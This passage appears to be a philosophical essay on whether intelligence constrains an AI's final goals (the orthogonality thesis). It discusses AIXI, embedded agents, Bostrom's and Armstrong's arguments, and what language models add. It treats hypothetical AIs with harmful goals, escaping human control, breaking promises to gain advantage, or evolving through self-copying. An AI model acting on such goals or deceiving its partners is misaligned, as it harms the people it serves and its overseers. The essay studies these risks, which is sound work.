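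Beren Millidge develops the point about computational demands in *orthogonality is expensive*. In a fully factored agent, a world model predicts consequences, a reward function ranks them and a planner finds the best plan, so a designer can replace any part without changing the others. Many trained systems instead learn a policy that maps observations directly to actions, and they may learn only facts about the world that are relevant to the reward. A policy learned for one reward may be useless for another. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* calls planning at the moment of choice "direct" optimisation and using answers learned in advance "amortised" optimisation.

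Suppose that planning takes a million simulated futures per decision, and that the agent will make a million decisions. Planning each time takes 10<sup>12</sup> simulations. If training a policy takes as much computation as a billion simulations, and each decision then takes as much as one, the total is about 10<sup>9</sup>, a thousand times less. However, each new goal requires another billion simulations' worth of training.

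But the agent with the new goal needs no more resources than the old one did. Millidge distinguishes orthogonality in design, where we can construct an AI for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, where a single AI can switch between arbitrary goals while operating, and says he is discussing only the second. Readers replied that orthogonality in design is the core of the thesis, and he agreed that he needed a better name for his subject, perhaps "well-factoredness". His case therefore does not refute the premise. It does weaken the Oracle argument, which requires one system whose planning serves whatever goal someone attaches to it. If skill and goal are fused in the superintelligences that need the fewest resources, an oracle might need far more.

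One of those readers suggested that foundation models, the large models behind current chatbots, have a limited orthogonality because they are good at pursuing any goal that a human might plausibly have. If so, swapping one goal for another may take little work across a wide range of goals, although a goal given in a model's instructions need not be its final goal.

Two objections in the discussion of Armstrong's draft challenge the premise more directly. One concerns physical size. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a large, fast AI has to consist of many parts that act on slightly outdated information about one another. The commenter who raised this objection suspected that under some value systems the parts would fight one another, and that few arrangements would work. A defender can answer that parts which all want paperclips have good reason to cooperate, but this assumes that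 every part reliably has the same goal.

The other objection is that an AI may need philosophical ability to improve itself beyond some level, and that this ability may also lead any mind that has it to the same final goal. Armstrong replied that the suggestion sounds much less plausible if "philosophical ability" is replaced with "mathematical ability", and asked what made philosophy different. The commenter answered that improving one's decision theory and choosing one's goals are both questions about what one ought to do, and that the minds we know that are good at one tend to do the other. If the objection were right, no efficient agent above that level could have any other goal. However, the evidence is thin because it comes almost entirely from humans.

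### Agents inside the world

AIXI is separate from the environment it acts on. It is incomputable and considers only computable environments, so none of them contains AIXI. Critics have therefore suggested that it might drop an anvil on its own hardware to see what would happen. A real agent runs on a machine that it can damage or alter, and other agents can study and predict it.

This doesn't undermine the search through finite programs, because each program gets its score by running on hardware inside the world, and one that destroys its own computer scores badly. But it does make AIXI poor evidence for the premise. Showing that an agent nothing can affect could be given any goal doesn't show the same for an agent that can tamper with its own goals.

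*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory of AIXI to agents that are part of the world they model. Such an agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, and has beliefs about whole universes that include itself. Its list of possible universes must contain the true one. This is difficult when two agents model each other, because adding one agent's policy to the other's list changes what the other does, which changes the first agent's best policy. Meulemans and colleagues prove that some lists are rich enough to contain the agents that use them.

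Embedded agents can behave differently from AIXI even when they have the same goals. In a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An embedded agent can treat its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice, and so cooperate. It can also get stuck in a new way, by treating any departure from its habits as evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. Meulemans and colleagues show that for any deterministic policy and environment, some set of starting beliefs makes that policy the agent's best response. An embedded agent therefore needs good starting beliefs to be intelligent, just as AIXI does.

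In this theory the rewards can still be chosen freely, so being part of the world does not by itself tie intelligence to particular goals. But the universal version of the agent weighs every computable universe, which no real machine can do, so the theory doesn't show whether a feasible agent would need more computing resources for one goal than for another.

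## How much possibility does the thesis need?

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can also answer the objection without finding a feasible agent, by saying that the thesis was only ever about what is possible in principle. AIXI would then be enough, because critics who raise the objection accept that AIXI shows a logical possibility. Armstrong would need the missing premise about computing resources only for a stronger claim.

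### Bostrom's wording

In 2012 Bostrom called intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", then restated this as a claim about what could "in principle" be combined. He pictures a graph with these two axes, where each point is a logically possible artificial agent, subject to some "weak constraints". A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for a complex goal. An agent may also count as having a goal only if the goal is built into how it makes decisions, which takes processing power. Like Armstrong, he makes an exception for minds that want to be stupid.

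Footnote 4 of the same paper is the best evidence for the modest reading. Bostrom writes there that the thesis implies that most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, but does not imply that it would be "practically easy" to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans, even if we knew how to construct the intelligence.

But an agent that is hard to build may still be possible to build. The footnote leaves open whether such agents could physically exist and whether people could make them with enough effort. Elsewhere in the paper Bostrom seems to assume that they could, since he says it would be easier to create an AI that counts grains of sand than one with human-like values. His point about memory also matters little for agents that need only be logically possible, since a stupid one could have any amount of memory. The footnote shows that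 he did not think goals would be easy to install, but it does not show that he would have accepted AIXI as enough to support the thesis.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* doesn't settle the matter either. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) compares the book with his earlier paper and points out that the book no longer calls the constraints weak. The book's one-sentence definition keeps "in principle" but drops the phrase about possible agents varying freely. A blog review, *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), found little difference between the arguments in the book and those in the paper.

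### Stronger and weaker versions

Armstrong's fallback thesis for AIs that people could build is that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on the final goals an agent could have. This is still a claim about which goals are possible, not which are likely. Suppose high intelligence rules out only three of a thousand possible goals, but every developer wants one of the same five goals and knows how to install it. High intelligence then puts almost no constraint on an AI's goals, yet we can be sure that any given AI has one of those five.

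Arbital's article distinguishes several versions of the thesis. In the weak form, making paperclips is a tractable goal, so there is a possible agent that pursues it. In the strong form, this agent also need not be twisted, inefficient or unable to reflect on itself, because pursuing the goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself.

The sheer number of possible minds also gives a sceptic reason to accept only an "ultraweak" version of the thesis, that some possible mind wants paperclips. If a million bits describe a mind, there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible minds, so this claim has that many chances to be true, but so does the claim that some mind believes 2 + 2 = 5. A mind that believes this might be feeble, hard to specify or unlikely ever to exist, and the argument doesn't rule out the same for a mind that wants paperclips.

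An agent with unlimited resources can support only the weak form of the thesis, because the strong form is about how much difficulty a goal adds. Christiano (2015) asked whether an "arbitrarily powerful" agent could be a dumb search with an enormous computer or had to be efficient. He thought requiring efficiency made more sense, because efficiency matters for forecasting. He also thought it was the only option if "can exist" meant physically possible, since any physical system probably has limited resources.

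Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) point out in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that the environment matters too. One could claim that in every environment more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal, or only that for more or less any such pair there is some environment where the two are compatible.

Their counterexamples come from game theory and affect only the claim about every environment. Suppose a paperclip maximiser needs help from Alice that is worth 100 paperclips, and promises her a reward that would reduce its total by 10. Once she has helped, it does better by breaking the promise. Alice foresees this and refuses, so it gets nothing. If it first rewrites its utility function so that it also cares about keeping promises, and she can see that it has done so, it ends up with 90. The maximiser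 therefore has a reason to change its utility function, because the change gets it more paperclips.

An AI far more powerful than everyone else would have no such reason, because it wouldn't need to worry about how others treat it. But Miller and colleagues expect competition among many evenly matched AIs to push the survivors towards almost the same utility function, with only a small weight left on what each originally wanted.

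A defender can answer that the paperclip maximiser was already intelligent when it decided to change, so high intelligence and that goal did coexist for a while. This is enough for Armstrong's thesis, which is about which agents can exist, not how long their goals last. But the answer fails in a world so competitive that no pure paperclip maximiser ever became intelligent. And if the thesis is only that some environment would allow the combination, that environment may be nothing like ours, which is the same problem the AIXI argument has.

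### What would refute each claim

How much possibility a defender needs depends on the opponent.

| Opponent's claim | What it takes to refute it |
|---|---|
| Intelligence entails morality by definition | A logically possible agent that is intelligent and immoral |
| No physical superintelligence could be immoral | A physically possible one |
| People could not build an immoral superintelligence, even if they tried | A practically possible one |
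| The superintelligences we build will be moral | Evidence about how people will build them and what goals result |

AIXI is useful only against the claim in the top row, but people have defended claims of that kind. Armstrong cites the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued that all agents must respect one another's rights to freedom and well-being, and A. Kornai, who thought Gewirth's argument a worthwhile starting point for work on the morality of AI. A more recent essay, *The Orthogonality Thesis Is Not Obviously True*, argues from moral realism, the view that some things are objectively worth pursuing. It argues that a vastly intelligent being would realise what those things were and would pursue them if it were really rational. After considering several objections, the essay gives the orthogonality thesis a probability of about 50%.

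Bostrom tries to avoid this argument by leaving an agent's ends out of his definition of intelligence. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, a system could plan very well but lack whatever faculty that understanding requires.

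This definition has a drawback. According to Müller and Cannon (2021), the usual argument that AI threatens human existence relies on two notions of intelligence. The orthogonality thesis needs instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to given ends. The prediction that machines will surpass us and escape our control needs general intelligence. Leonard Dung explains in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* why the difference might matter. Müller and Cannon argue that even humans can ask whether their goals are reasonable and morally defensible, and one may think that a superintelligence could too. AIXI never questions its reward, so on this view it is not an example of the intelligence that people fear.

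Arbital answers that words don't change what a machine can do. If an agent can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture the energy of a star, it is dangerous whether or not we call it intelligent. That is a good answer if an agent that never reconsiders its final goal could build such things. But AIXI cannot settle whether it could do so with finite resources, which is a question about physical possibility. The definition therefore settles the argument in the top row but moves the dispute to the row below.

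### Who denies the weak thesis?

Wei Dai quoted footnote 4 in a comment on Armstrong's short 2012 post about uncontrollable superintelligence. If Bostrom, Armstrong and Yudkowsky meant only theoretical possibility, he asked, "who are they arguing against?" He wondered whether any AI researcher thought that a builder with unlimited intelligence and computing power could not create AIs with diverse goals.

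Armstrong partly answers this in a note at the top of his draft, where he says he was writing mainly for philosophers, not AI programmers. He was targeting the instinct that a smart enough AI would figure out the right morality and everything would be fine, and he would count the paper a success if it made people who think so argue for it. Another commenter on the 2012 post explained how moral realists often reach that conclusion. They reason that morality is what one ought to do, and that a superintelligence will know more facts than we do, including moral ones, and will be better at acting on what it knows. So such opponents exist, although Wei Dai had asked about AI researchers.

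A reply to his comment raises a more serious problem. The argument that AI will be dangerous has several steps, and each needs a probability that is not negligible. Suppose the steps are that someone builds a superintelligence, that it has a harmful goal, and that nobody can stop it. If their probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5, each given the steps before it, the probability of danger is 0.05. If we know only that the middle step is possible, its probability could just as well be one in a billion, making the total one in four billion. The commenter compared acting on such an argument to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money by threatening an enormous harm that almost certainly won't happen.

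The weak thesis can't establish the missing probability, but it can still remove a false assurance. Suppose an engineer sees no need to check a machine's goals because she believes that any machine that intelligent will be good. One counterexample would refute that belief. She could still claim that nearly all such machines will be good, but she would need evidence beyond the machine's intelligence. Armstrong claims little more than this for his paper, writing that its relevance for AI designers is "mainly limited to a warning" that intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

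However, the engineer was talking only about machines that can exist, so a counterexample must be at least physically possible, and AIXI isn't. Arbital draws two practical conclusions from the thesis: that it is possible to build a nice AI, and that it is possible to fail in the attempt and get an AI that won't decide to be nice anyway. These require more than physical possibility, because they are about what people could build. Defenders who claim only possibility in principle can keep the thesis, but they lose their main reason for caring about it.

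If, as Christiano suspected, the thesis is more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips, its failure would not restore the engineer's confidence either.

### The range of human motives

Armstrong's best evidence about buildable agents comes from people. If even one person has ever had a goal, and we can program an AI at all, he thinks it reasonable to assume that we could build a human-level AI with a similar goal. This follows immediately if the AI is a digital copy of that person's brain. His examples of human variety include saints, serial killers, firefighters, conceptual artists and the crowds who once enjoyed public executions.

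Armstrong then suggests ways to produce AIs with more extreme or unusual goals. Developers could reward a copy of a saint for ever more saintly behaviour, or run whole societies of fast AIs under different evolutionary pressures. They might also take a charity worker who is obsessed with saving lives in distant countries, without wanting to meet the people saved, and replace "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips", though Armstrong admits that this is more speculative. They could also build an "anti-agent" that wants only to frustrate another agent's plans, as some vengeful people nearly do. He concludes that such methods could almost certainly produce a human-level AI with any goal that humans can understand.

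This argument withstands the objection much better than the AIXI argument does, because nobody doubts that humans are physically possible. Human history refutes the claim that no physical agent of human intelligence could be cruel. But the saint and the serial killer both eat, sleep and want company, and neither has a single final goal. Armstrong says that people's instrumental goals seem far more varied than their final ones. Human history is therefore good evidence that agents with mixtures of human motives are possible, but poor evidence that pure paperclip maximisers are. It is also evidence only about human-level intelligence, while the claims in the table are about superintelligence.

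### The Bayesian thesis

In the 2012 draft, Armstrong added a "Bayesian" version of the thesis, about what we should believe given what we know. He claimed that, as far as we knew then, superintelligent AIs could be built with more or less any goals, if they could be built at all. He expected the range of goals to narrow as people learned how AIs would work, what their designers wanted and whether the designers could get it. On the eve of the first AIs, he wrote, the thesis would have "pretty much collapsed". An AI with any goal would still be possible in theory, but the likely outcome would be either the goals the designers wanted or certain specific errors.

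Suppose an AI could have any of a hundred goals, and we have no idea which, so we give each a probability of 1%. Later we learn how developers train their systems, and we give 60% to the goal they intend, divide 30% among three known errors, and divide 10% among the other ninety-six goals. This changes the probabilities, but all hundred goals remain as possible as they were before. What we learn may also be bad news, since the most likely error could be a disaster.

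In the published paper, Armstrong replaced this section with a few sentences saying that a specific team will build the first AIs by specific methods, which will probably aim at a narrow target among the possible goals. That is a pity, because the draft explained more clearly why a thesis about possibility matters most when we know least, and why evidence about methods should gradually replace it.

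### What large language models add

Some of that evidence is now available, because developers have a method for producing very capable systems. They train a large language model to predict human text and then train it further on people's judgements of its answers. Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to such models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge. A model asked to continue the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly produce words of condemnation, which usually follow that phrase in its training text. It will not suggest feeding people into the factory if asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production.

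Heylighen also argues that intelligence in general needs values because of what he calls the frame problem. No agent can check every possible sequence of actions, so something has to pick out the few worth considering. He says values do this in animals, as when a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before it can be poisoned, and that a learned sense of what is plausible does it in language models. He expects that forcing a model to serve a single utility function would bring the problem back and make the model less intelligent.

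But exhaustive search is impossible for any goal, moral or not, so the frame problem doesn't favour one goal over another. An agent that wants paperclips also needs a filter, but it could learn one that picks out what is relevant to paperclips. Chess programs already do something like this. They aim only at winning, and they play better than any human by learning which positions tend to lead to a win. Heylighen can fairly reply that chess is a closed world and that such shortcuts may not carry over to an open one. Even so, his argument shows only that intelligence needs some values, not that it needs ours.

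In any case, he does not deny the weak thesis. At the end of *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* he warns that AI agents selected for surviving and copying themselves could evolve values that conflict with human ones, and that their intelligence would make them more dangerous than a computer virus. He therefore accepts that an intelligent machine with bad goals is possible. His claim about language models belongs in the bottom row of the table, as an argument that today's method makes decent values likely.

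A more direct test would be to train copies of one capable model towards different goals and then measure what each can still do. Suppose the original solves 80% of a set of programming problems, a copy trained to promote its users' welfare solves 79%, and a copy trained to promote paperclips at its users' expense solves 78%. That would suggest that changing the goal reduces performance only slightly at this level of ability, which is the kind of evidence that the premise about lost performance needs. If the paperclip copy solved only 40%, that would support critics of the thesis, unless the extra training itself had damaged the model. Another copy, trained for just as long towards an odd but harmless goal, would help distinguish these explanations.

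The paperclip copy might only have learned to act as if it wanted paperclips in situations like its training, so even a clear result would not show that it wanted them for their own sake. The result would also be poor evidence of how often ordinary training produces such a goal, because the experimenters would have chosen the goal themselves.
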